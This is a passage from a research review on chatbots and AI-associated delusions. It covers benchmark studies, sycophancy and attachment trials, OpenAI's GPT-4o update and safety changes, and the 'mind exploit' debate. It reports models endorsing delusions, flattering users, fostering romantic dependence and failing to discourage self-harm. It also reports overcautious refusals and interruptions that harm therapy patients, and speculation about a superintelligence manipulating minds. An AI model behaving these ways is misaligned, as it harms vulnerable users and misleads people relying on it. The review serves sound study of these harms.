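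|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change; already risky without any history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Riskier |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Much riskier and less safe |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safer |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safer and slightly less risky |

GPT-4o changed the most. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. When Lee asked about its inner life, it answered "I don't experience emotions or consciousness" with no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" after the full conversation. The test used the original May 2024 release, not the more flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

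Nicholls and colleagues conclude that reinforcing delusions is a preventable failure, since two of the models largely avoided it. That conclusion is fair for these replies, but they all followed from a single invented conversation, and the researchers collected only one reply per model to almost every message. The conversation also used another model's words, which some models may reject more readily than their own.

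*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations from real users rather than an invented one. It used 589 excerpts, mostly of about 20 messages, from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The logs belong to the same collection that Moore's earlier study analysed. After each user message, the model being tested received the real conversation so far and wrote its own reply. An AI judge then checked the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. The judge agreed with human raters 77.9 per cent of the time.

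GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3 per cent of the replies tested for it, compared with 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, which is a large improvement. The rate in the original conversations was 86.2 per cent, even though GPT-4o had written most of those replies too. Comparing GPT-5.4 with that figure would exaggerate the improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly.

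Newer models were not always better. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3 per cent, so OpenAI's models became worse before they improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1 per cent and Grok 4.20 about 70 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviour, such as romantic interest, about twice as often as the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0 against 13.6 per cent). GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0 per cent for the original chatbots, but still failed to do so in more than a third.

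Longer conversation histories made the results worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusion-related behaviour as the history grew. The bad examples in earlier replies did not fully explain these changes.

This seems to contradict the finding that GPT-5.2 became safer with a longer history. The results may differ because of what the extra messages revealed. Lee's test messages could look like fiction or philosophy on their own, and the history showed that he was ill. In the real excerpts, the last 20 messages usually made the problem clear, so the earlier ones added little new warning. If so, a longer conversation may improve a recent model's responses when the added messages contain new warning signs, but worsen them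 when the messages only add length.

Companies can reduce the effect of conversation length. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation went on, while the October version stayed more stable.

### What a delusion adds to distress

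A chatbot that fails a deluded user might have trouble with delusions in particular, or it might handle all distress badly. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by simulating each user with and without a delusion, such as a belief in a spiritual mission. The researchers used 40 real case reports to create 30 fictional users, and an AI model played each of them in 16-turn conversations. In both versions, the user's distress grew until it included thoughts of self-harm or of harming someone else. The researchers ran 4,200 conversations with six models.

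When users were distressed but not deluded, fewer than 6 per cent of any model's replies confirmed a delusion. When users were deluded, the figure stayed below 5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but rose to 41 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and to between 53 and 61 per cent for three smaller models. The low rates for users who weren't deluded are partly a result of the test's design, since those users had no delusion to confirm.

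The models recognised distress about equally often whether or not it was part of a delusion, but were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help when it was. Instructing them to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve this. Instructing them to look for delusions and plan a suitable response made them less likely to confirm delusions, but they still directed deluded users to help less often than other distressed users.

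Anyone can download and run the four weaker models, including on services without a large company's safeguards. Improvements in the best-known chatbots therefore do not protect everyone.

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a chatbot's effect on the user as well as its replies. They identified 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling detached from reality. They matched these people with others who wrote similarly but about subjects such as cooking or engineering. A small AI model, GPT-5-nano, read five of a person's posts and imitated that person in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model.

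A program then rated how closely each message resembled posts from the first set of communities. The ratings rose steadily for users modelled on people from those communities, and stayed level or fell for the others. Shimgekar and colleagues report an average increase of 233 per cent relative to the comparison group, and describe this as evidence that AI can amplify delusion-related language.

The comparison does not isolate what the chatbot contributed, because both groups talked to one. An AI model told to imitate someone who writes about paranoia may write more about it as the conversation continues, whoever is replying. In a second experiment, the chatbot adjusted its replies according to the simulated user's current rating. The increases became much smaller, so the replies did affect what the simulated user wrote. But the simulated user was a language model, which tends to continue whatever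 text it receives. The simulated conversations about paranoia by Dohnány and colleagues have the same weakness.

### How current are the results?

| Test | Source of the user's messages | Length | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues | A clinician's scripts | 12 user messages | GPT-5 |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | One fixed script | 30 user messages | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
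| Nicholls and colleagues | A researcher's role-play | Up to 116 turns, then a test message | GPT-5.2 Instant |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | An AI imitating Reddit users | 34 turns | GPT-5 |
| Moore and colleagues | Real chat logs | About 20 messages, or up to 350 more | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Aquilina and colleagues | An AI playing fictional people | 16 turns | GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 |

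Companies have replaced most of these models. The September 2026 test of how chatbots respond to refused referrals included Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are newer than any Claude or Gemini model in the table. The older results still help in interpreting past cases, many of which involved GPT-4o, but they are a poor guide to what users would encounter today.

Researchers also usually test the models through a programming interface. They almost never test the apps that people use, as Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. An app may add its own instructions and a memory of earlier conversations, either of which could change the replies. Their study compared the interface with the apps in 56 conversations of 20 turns.

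### Flattery and real quarrels

The strongest experiments on people concern ordinary disagreements. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. The researchers first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models were also given accounts of quarrels in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and they sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

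In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that tended to take their side or one that did not. Those whose chatbot tended to take their side rated themselves about 25 per cent higher on being in the right than the others did, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the two experiments where people only imagined a quarrel and read one reply, with ratings of being in the right 62 and 43 per cent higher and willingness to make amends 28 and 21 per cent lower.

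Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human changed these effects. People were more affected if they considered the adviser objective, which fits the suggestion that a chatbot persuades partly through its apparent authority. People also trusted the flattering replies more.

Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the difference in the chatbots' replies almost certainly caused the difference in participants' judgement. But because everyone received a reply, it is unclear whether the flattering chatbot made people more sure of themselves, the other one made them less sure, or both. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* describes a design that could distinguish these possibilities by adding a third group that makes a decision without talking to a chatbot.

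The *Science* experiments support the first step in the feedback loop, in which agreement strengthens a belief the person already holds. They do not show that the loop continues, because each participant had only one brief exchange. Believing that one is right in a quarrel is also very different from having a delusion.

### Weeks of conversation

The longer trials measured loneliness, dependence and attachment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

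The choice of chatbot made little difference. After allowing for time spent, people who used the engaging voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text (by an estimated 0.03 on a four-point scale) and slightly less dependent on the chatbot (by an estimated 0.11 on a five-point scale). People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own.

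In the trial's best-known result, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a length of time, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could explain the drop.

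*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence on attachment. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the AI, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations, and randomly assigned participants to them. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

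People who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people who used the colder versions, by about 6 points out of 100, and felt better understood by about 10 points. People became most attached to the moderately warm versions. At first people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4. Over the same weeks they became sadder about parting from the AI, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access to it. Four weeks of use did not clearly improve their psychological or social health.

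This is the best experimental support for the idea that a chatbot's design can make people dependent on it. Loneliness cannot explain the result, because participants were randomly assigned to the warmer versions. But the effect was modest, and feeling a little sadder at the end of a conversation is very different from giving up sleep or work to continue it.

Flattery may also affect how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. One lasted three weeks, and by the end participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives. If that continued for months, they could lose touch with some of the people who might question a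 false belief, but the study did not follow them for that long.

None of these trials measured paranoia or how firmly people held a delusion, and no other randomised trial of chatbot use appears to have done so. The closest evidence comes from the number puzzle described earlier, in which an agreeable chatbot left people more confident in a wrong rule.

### Why the two kinds of test do not meet

A simulated user cannot lose sleep, stop taking medication or become ill. Its "delusion" is text that a researcher or an AI model wrote, and in most of the scripted tests its next message does not depend on the chatbot's reply. Even a real person's messages would not be enough to judge their state of mind. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They suggest asking people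 after a conversation how certain they are, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and recording how they sleep that night.

Volunteers can become ill, but researchers have a duty to prevent it, so they usually exclude people in a crisis, watch for signs of harm and limit exposure. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Brooks averaged roughly 14 hours a day, about 30 times as much as the heaviest user.

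The trials are also far too small to detect psychosis. At ordinary rates, the 2,028 people in the British trial would be expected to have about 0.04 first episodes in four weeks. If the AI had made psychosis ten times as likely, they would be expected to have 0.4, so the researchers would probably still have seen no cases. The absence of reported psychosis in these trials is therefore not evidence that chatbots are safe.

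The experiments have shown that some chatbots endorse delusions, and that endorsement can make healthy people more confident that they are right in a quarrel. They have not tested whether endorsement also strengthens delusions in vulnerable people, or whether weeks of it can make them ill.

### What a decisive trial would look like

A small experiment would be enough to answer the first of these questions. Patients who already have mild delusions and use a chatbot at home could talk to one for half an hour in a clinic. Researchers would randomly assign each patient to the ordinary product or to a version that acknowledges their feelings without endorsing their beliefs. A clinician would measure how firmly the patient held the delusion before and after the conversation, then check on them the next day. Nobody would receive a worse chatbot than the one they already used. Morrin and colleagues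 propose supervised experiments of this kind that vary the chatbot's sycophancy and the way the conversation ends.

A trial to test whether chatbots cause illness would have to be much larger, and its size would depend mainly on who took part. The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference within a year. The first two rows assume that people using the safer chatbot have first episodes at the average rate given earlier. The rates in the last two rows are invented for illustration.

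| Participants and outcome | Rate with the ordinary chatbot | Rate with the safer chatbot | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users, first episode of psychosis | 29.3 per 100,000 | 26.6 per 100,000 | 6.2 million |
| General users, first episode of psychosis | 53.2 per 100,000 | 26.6 per 100,000 | 89,000 |
| People at high risk, first episode of psychosis | 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
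| People who have recovered from psychosis, relapse | 30% | 24% | 860 |

Only a company that can give different versions of its chatbot to different users could conceivably run a trial with 6.2 million people in each group, and it would still need their consent and access to their health records. The trial in the third row is the most realistic way to find out whether chatbots can cause a first episode of psychosis. Early-psychosis clinics in several countries could recruit 6,400 people at high risk who already use chatbots and follow them for a year. The trial in the last row would be easier still, but could show only that chatbots make an existing illness return.

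A trial of the same 6,400 people could also help separate the effect of what a chatbot writes from the effect of lost sleep. Half of them, chosen at random, would use a less agreeable chatbot. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would lose access to their chatbot at midnight. If losing access at midnight reduced illness but the less agreeable chatbot did not, the chatbot's agreement would matter less than many researchers now suppose.

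Some participants in such a trial would switch to another product, because people prefer flattering chatbots. The researchers would have to analyze these people in their original groups, since those who left might be the ones most at risk, but including them this way would make any real effect look smaller. An independent committee would need to see the results as they came in and stop the trial if either group was clearly doing worse. Even the group with the blunter chatbot could do worse, since that chatbot might drive away people who had nobody else to talk to.

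The trial would compare two chatbots, so it could not show how many people would have stayed well without using one. Researchers could estimate that by offering a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users help with cutting down, then comparing how many people in each half became ill.

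## Does changing the chatbot change the outcome?

If a chatbot's replies harm people, better replies should do less harm. Since 2025, companies have changed their chatbots repeatedly, sometimes for hundreds of millions of people within days. The history of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model involved in many of the reported cases, comes closest to a natural experiment, which is a change that researchers can study like an experiment even though they did not arrange it.

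### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o more flattering on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It later explained that its automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' reaction. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

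On Sunday night OpenAI rewrote the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. An August 2025 essay with the same title as Hua's study, *AI induced psychosis*, reproduces both versions. The old instructions included "try to match the user's vibe", and the new ones included "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday the company started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

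The update was live for about four days, too short a time to reveal much about its effect on illness. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and at the average rate roughly 1,460 of them would have a first episode of psychosis in any four days. If the update had raised their risk by 10 per cent, there would have been about 146 more cases, scattered across the world. Many of these people would not have seen a doctor for weeks, and nobody was counting the cases.

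Two of the best-known cases also fall outside those four days. Adam Raine died on 11 April, before the update, and Allan Brooks began his conversation about pi in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. If GPT-4o contributed to what happened to them, it did so in its ordinary versions, and withdrawing the update did not remove the cause.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI made a larger change on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, changing a chatbot's instructions has less effect than changing its training. The company therefore scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the scores to train it. On a fixed set of conversations likely to draw out flattery, the average score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. OpenAI's public announcement described this as a fall in sycophantic replies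 from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent.

A model trained to get a good score may improve its score more than its behaviour. But in early tests on real conversations, sycophancy was also 69 per cent less common in those with free users and 75 per cent less common in those with paying users.

Those early tests resembled the experiment that researchers want. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users at the same time, so growing use or alarming news stories affect all the groups alike. OpenAI could have asked people in each group how they were sleeping, or how sure they were of an unusual belief, but the results it published concern only the chatbot's replies.

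The switch to GPT-5 is harder to interpret as a before-and-after comparison. Publicity, lawsuits and the number of users were all growing, so the timing of hospital cases cannot isolate GPT-4o's effect. Not everyone switched, either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after users objected to losing it. OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to an announcement quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*.

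OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Outside developers could still use it in their own programs. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate it. The users who were most attached to GPT-4o, and perhaps most at risk from it, were therefore the most likely to keep using it. A study that compared users' health before and after the removal would tend to underestimate any benefit of removing it.

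### What companies do now

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations that showed acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which the company said apply safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, a small team reviews the conversation and may contact the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

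An update in October 2025 targeted severe mental illness, suicide and emotional reliance directly. OpenAI tested the new version of GPT-5 in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies in hard cases, rated by clinicians | Acceptable replies in hard cases, rated automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
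| Suicide or self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The 27 per cent in the first row is for a version of GPT-5 released in August, after OpenAI had cut sycophancy by more than half. A chatbot can evidently flatter people much less and still respond badly to someone who is psychotic or manic.

The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the automated ratings suggest. Part of the difference may be because the clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, so there is no undisputed standard for a model to meet.

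In May 2026 OpenAI described a way to connect warning signs from separate conversations. If someone mentions suicide on Monday and makes an ambiguous request on Thursday, a short "safety summary" of the first conversation can affect the reply to the second. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company's recent updates improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 50 per cent in long single conversations and by 39 per cent in tests across several conversations.

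These percentages come from deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.1 system card that the test conversations are usually very long and already contain bad replies from older models. Its August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card describes tests built around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. The scores can be used to compare models on the same cases, but they don't measure how many bad replies people receive in ordinary use.

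Independent testers have also found large improvements. In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, published the results of more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o and other models of its generation. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, but many would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, not in the apps.

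Flattery also persists in conversations about some subjects. According to Anthropic's own figures, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. Both subjects are prominent in accounts of AI-associated delusions.

### Protection for teenagers

Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their accounts to a teenager's. A parent can set quiet hours and may receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in danger. In August 2026 the company added ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter settings for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compares the product before and after this change, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American children's media organisation, and receives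 some funding from AI companies.

With the new settings on, ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the mental-health conversations where it should have. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. When testers registered as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13, it acknowledged their age but never switched them to the teenage version.

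Some results were worse than before the launch. The new settings may not be the cause, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model over the same weeks. But a safeguard that works only sometimes can add a new risk, because a parent who relies on the alerts could be less watchful than one who has never heard of them.

### Are users any healthier?

All of these results describe what chatbots write. No company or independent group appears to have published a study showing that a safer version led to fewer psychotic episodes, suicide attempts or hospital admissions. An August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* covered 119 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend break reminders and prompts to sleep, but list testing prevention strategies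 as future work.

Reducing a chatbot's bad replies does not necessarily reduce harm by the same proportion. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in 10 per cent of its replies, and its company cuts this by 65 per cent, to 3.5 per cent. For a user who raises the same idea 20 times, the chance of at least one endorsement would fall from 88 per cent to 51 per cent. The change would prevent less than half of the harm if a single endorsement is enough to cause it, but could prevent nearly all of it if harm requires an unbroken run of endorsements, as in a long spiral.

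The woman who believed she could reach her dead brother relapsed while using GPT-5, so a safer model does not rule out another episode either. We cannot tell from her case how many other people the change protected.

### Chatbots that improve people's mood

Experiments have measured how therapy chatbots affect people's symptoms. Many of these chatbots use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question distorted thoughts. A 2026 meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, combined ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants. People who used a chatbot finished with depression scores 0.40 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison groups, so the average user did better than about 66 per cent of people in those groups. In eight studies of anxiety, the chatbots made no clear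 difference.

The benefit may not last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials that found smaller improvements in depression and anxiety, and no substantial effect on either after three months. Most early therapy chatbots followed scripts rather than writing their own replies. Therabot writes its own, and Suhas and colleagues consider a 210-person trial of it the most rigorous to date. The trial reported fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety and a lower risk of eating disorders.

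The trial most relevant to ordinary chatbots is *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 147 adults to a chatbot app designed for therapy, to ChatGPT or to no chatbot for three weeks. The ChatGPT group talked to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them, mostly using GPT-4o. On the main depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved by almost half a standard deviation more than the group with no chatbot. The therapy app did not clearly outperform ChatGPT.

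Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, well-being or the score on a second depression questionnaire. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect to be helped often report feeling better. The trial is still some evidence that text from a machine can affect a person's state of mind, and that GPT-4o did not harm everyone who used it. The model may have slightly lifted the mood of people who talked to it for half an hour a week, and may also have helped to sustain delusions in a few people who talked to it all night.

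The therapy trials don't show that chatbots can cause psychosis. They measured moderate changes in mood among people who wanted to feel better, and a method that can relieve low mood may not be able to produce a delusion.

Nobody reported a safety incident in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, but it excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. Even with no incidents among the 104 people who had a chatbot, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. In a separate pilot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8 per cent of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided they didn't need to contact any of these people. Someone using an ordinary chatbot alone at home usually has no staff reviewing safety alerts.

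### The costs of caution

Safety training can make a chatbot worse at helping. Prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, asks patients to describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress it causes. Suhas and colleagues had four AI models play the therapist in 250 such scenarios and a panel of AI judges score the replies. The models were excellent at acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for whether the reply suited the treatment. They interrupted the exercise to calm the patient, gave false reassurance or inserted crisis-line details.

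No patients took part, so this too is evidence about the chatbot's replies, not about what happens to patients. Interrupting would be right for many people who describe a trauma to a chatbot outside treatment. The chatbot has to guess whether the person is in treatment, and a wrong guess either way can hurt them.

A refusal is riskier when the user, like many participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, has nobody else they trust. A chatbot that gives such a person a phone number and then declines to continue avoids a harmful reply, but the person may spend the night alone. OpenAI acknowledged in January 2026 that ChatGPT's replies could be "overly cautious or preachy". Parental alerts carry a similar risk because a teenager who expects one may stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot and not tell anyone else either.

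Bluntly contradicting a delusion can drive the person away. OpenAI has published a model reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply first acknowledges that the user is frightened, then states plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then suggests calming exercises and asks whether the user would talk to a doctor, friend or relative. The doctors who treated the 19-year-old attached to "Noah" were more indirect and did not argue with him about whether the chatbot was right. Nobody has tested which approach works better when a chatbot uses it.

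Whether making a chatbot firmer helps overall depends partly on how many users leave and where they go. In an invented example, 20 in every 1,000 vulnerable users have a crisis each year with the existing chatbot, and a firmer version would halve that to 10. Some users dislike the firmer version and switch to a more flattering product, where the rate is 40 per 1,000. If a tenth of all the users switch, the overall rate falls to 13 per 1,000. If a third switch, it stays at 20. A company can see how many users stop writing after a firm reply, but it can't see whether they went to a doctor or started using a competitor's chatbot.

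## Is the human mind open to attack in the way software is?

Some writers on AI and computer security think the human mind has flaws much like those in software, so that the right input could push someone into a harmful belief or state regardless of their own judgement. If they are right, the reported cases of psychosis might be accidental examples of something an AI could one day do deliberately.

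### How a software attack works

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is an input that uses the flaw to make the program do something its designers did not intend. Heartbleed, a vulnerability disclosed in 2014, is a simple example. A computer could check that a web server was still responding by sending it a word, stating the word's length and requesting the word back. The vulnerability was that the server's software did not check the stated length. An attacker could exploit this by sending a five-letter word and claiming that it had thousands of letters. The server would then return the word along with whatever was next to it in memory, which might include passwords.

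A zero-day is a flaw that the defenders don't yet know about, so they have had no days to fix it. Heartbleed was a zero-day for about two years. Its discoverers announced it the same day the patch that fixed it came out. But 300,000 servers were still vulnerable two months later and 91,000 after five years, according to *Move 37 and the Coming Mindhack*, an April 2026 Quillette essay that applies these ideas to the brain.

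Heartbleed worked within seconds on any server running the flawed version. The attacker did not have to give the server a reason to comply.

### The case for the analogy

In a 2026 dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, makes the most forceful case that the human mind is open to this kind of attack. He imagines a quiz show about what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could do. One sceptical contestant keeps calling things impossible, and the host keeps replying that human researchers have already done them.

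In one of his examples, researchers recovered a secret key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub. The phone's calculations slightly changed the power supply, which changed the brightness of the light. In another, researchers made a computer send radio signals on mobile-phone frequencies by using its memory in a particular pattern. In a third, known as Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring cells change, even though it has no permission to alter them. A mathematical proof that the program never writes to those cells would not prevent this, because the proof assumes the hardware behaves normally.

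Yudkowsky argues that failing to imagine an attack is poor evidence that no attack exists. He does not argue that a superintelligence could do anything. The dialogue rules out travelling much faster than light, for example.

He also argues that nobody can write down a security condition that human minds satisfy. For a program, such a condition might be that it never writes to a certain part of memory. For a mind, he suggests never accepting an invalid argument, never entering a self-destructive state, or never passing a bad idea to someone else. People already fail all of these without AI. The sceptic insists that a stubborn person can always refuse to be persuaded. The other contestant replies that an AI could exploit that confidence by letting the person conclude that it is safe to keep talking.

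*Cognitive Security*, a preprint on protecting minds from manipulation, proposes formally defining cognitive security as a state in which "trusted boundaries" protect a person's or organisation's "cognitive assets". But this describes a goal, and nobody could use it to test whether a particular person is secure, so it does not refute Yudkowsky's claim.

Neither of his arguments shows that minds have exploits. His examples from computer security are all successes, and researchers rarely publish the many attacks that failed. The missing security condition shows only that people are fallible, which few would dispute. An exploit must dependably produce a failure that the attacker has chosen. Relatives, advertisers and swindlers can mislead a person about many things even if no sentence would make that person psychotic.

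### From science fiction to clickbait

Novelists imagined such an exploit years before today's AI chatbots. In Charles Stross's story "Antibodies" (2000), an AI plays psychedelic videos to break into viewers' brains. Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* (2006) calls irresistible persuasion "You-Gotta-Believe-Me".

Recent writers usually claim something less dramatic. In a 2026 opinion piece in the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, Vincent Ginis, a professor of mathematics, physics and AI in Brussels, and Sam Klein, a co-founder of the organisation Public AI, describe clickbait, scams and mass A/B testing as "brute-force attacks on the human mind", like guessing a password by trying endless combinations. The Quillette essay gives the example of the headline formula "You Won't Believe What Happens Next", which the website Upworthy found around 2013 by testing headlines on its readers. The essay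 compares this to a move by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program in 2016 that baffled expert players of the board game Go. It suggests that people may have explored only a small part of what can influence them.

That may be true, but a headline that gets a click is a very weak exploit. The reader loses a few seconds, and many readers scroll past. Frauds can do far more damage, but many of them work by giving false evidence to someone whose reasoning is sound. Ginis and Klein mention an employee of the engineering firm Arup who lost the company $25 million in 2024 after a video call in which all the other participants were AI-generated fakes. Most people would trust a meeting full of colleagues they recognized, and that trust is usually justified.

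*Intro to Reality Pentesting*, by K. Melton (writing as cptkj), takes the analogy furthest. It divides human cognition into five layers. The senses feed a "NeuroCompiler", which interprets their input before a person is aware of it, and this feeds a "Mind Kernel" of beliefs, memories and identity. The outer two layers are groups and whole cultures. Reflexes can turn a sensation into an action without conscious thought, and Melton regards this as a backdoor past a person's scepticism. The security expert Bruce Schneier recommended the essay in April 2026 in his post *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*. Some readers who commented on the post were less impressed, and one objected that the essay relied too heavily on the comparison between brains and computers.

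That reader has a point, because flinching at a loud noise bypasses judgement, but it doesn't follow that a false belief can enter the same way. Melton acknowledges other weaknesses. Nobody can patch people's habits overnight, researchers have no agreed way to score how serious a mental vulnerability is, and heavy-handed training in spotting manipulation can leave people distrusting everything. Melton also notes that people have no log of how they acquired a belief. A saved chatbot conversation partly fills that gap, because it shows what the person read, though not how they interpreted it.

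The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, a catalogue that Melton builds on, describes hacking as using an ability for something other than its original purpose. Its example is skateboarding, which uses the sense of balance people developed for walking. By that standard, much of education is also hacking. The catalogue has more than 350 entries, according to BSides Las Vegas' *Hacking Things That Think* (2024), but some are attacks on AI systems and self-driving cars, so the total does not measure how many ways there are to subvert a person.

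Ginis and Klein identify a deeper problem, which is that a mind has no specification. Software designers can say when someone has made a program misbehave because they know what it is meant to do. Without an equivalent for minds, it is hard to say where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins. Some of this difficulty disappears with psychosis and seizures, because doctors can recognise them as harmful without deciding what a mind is for.

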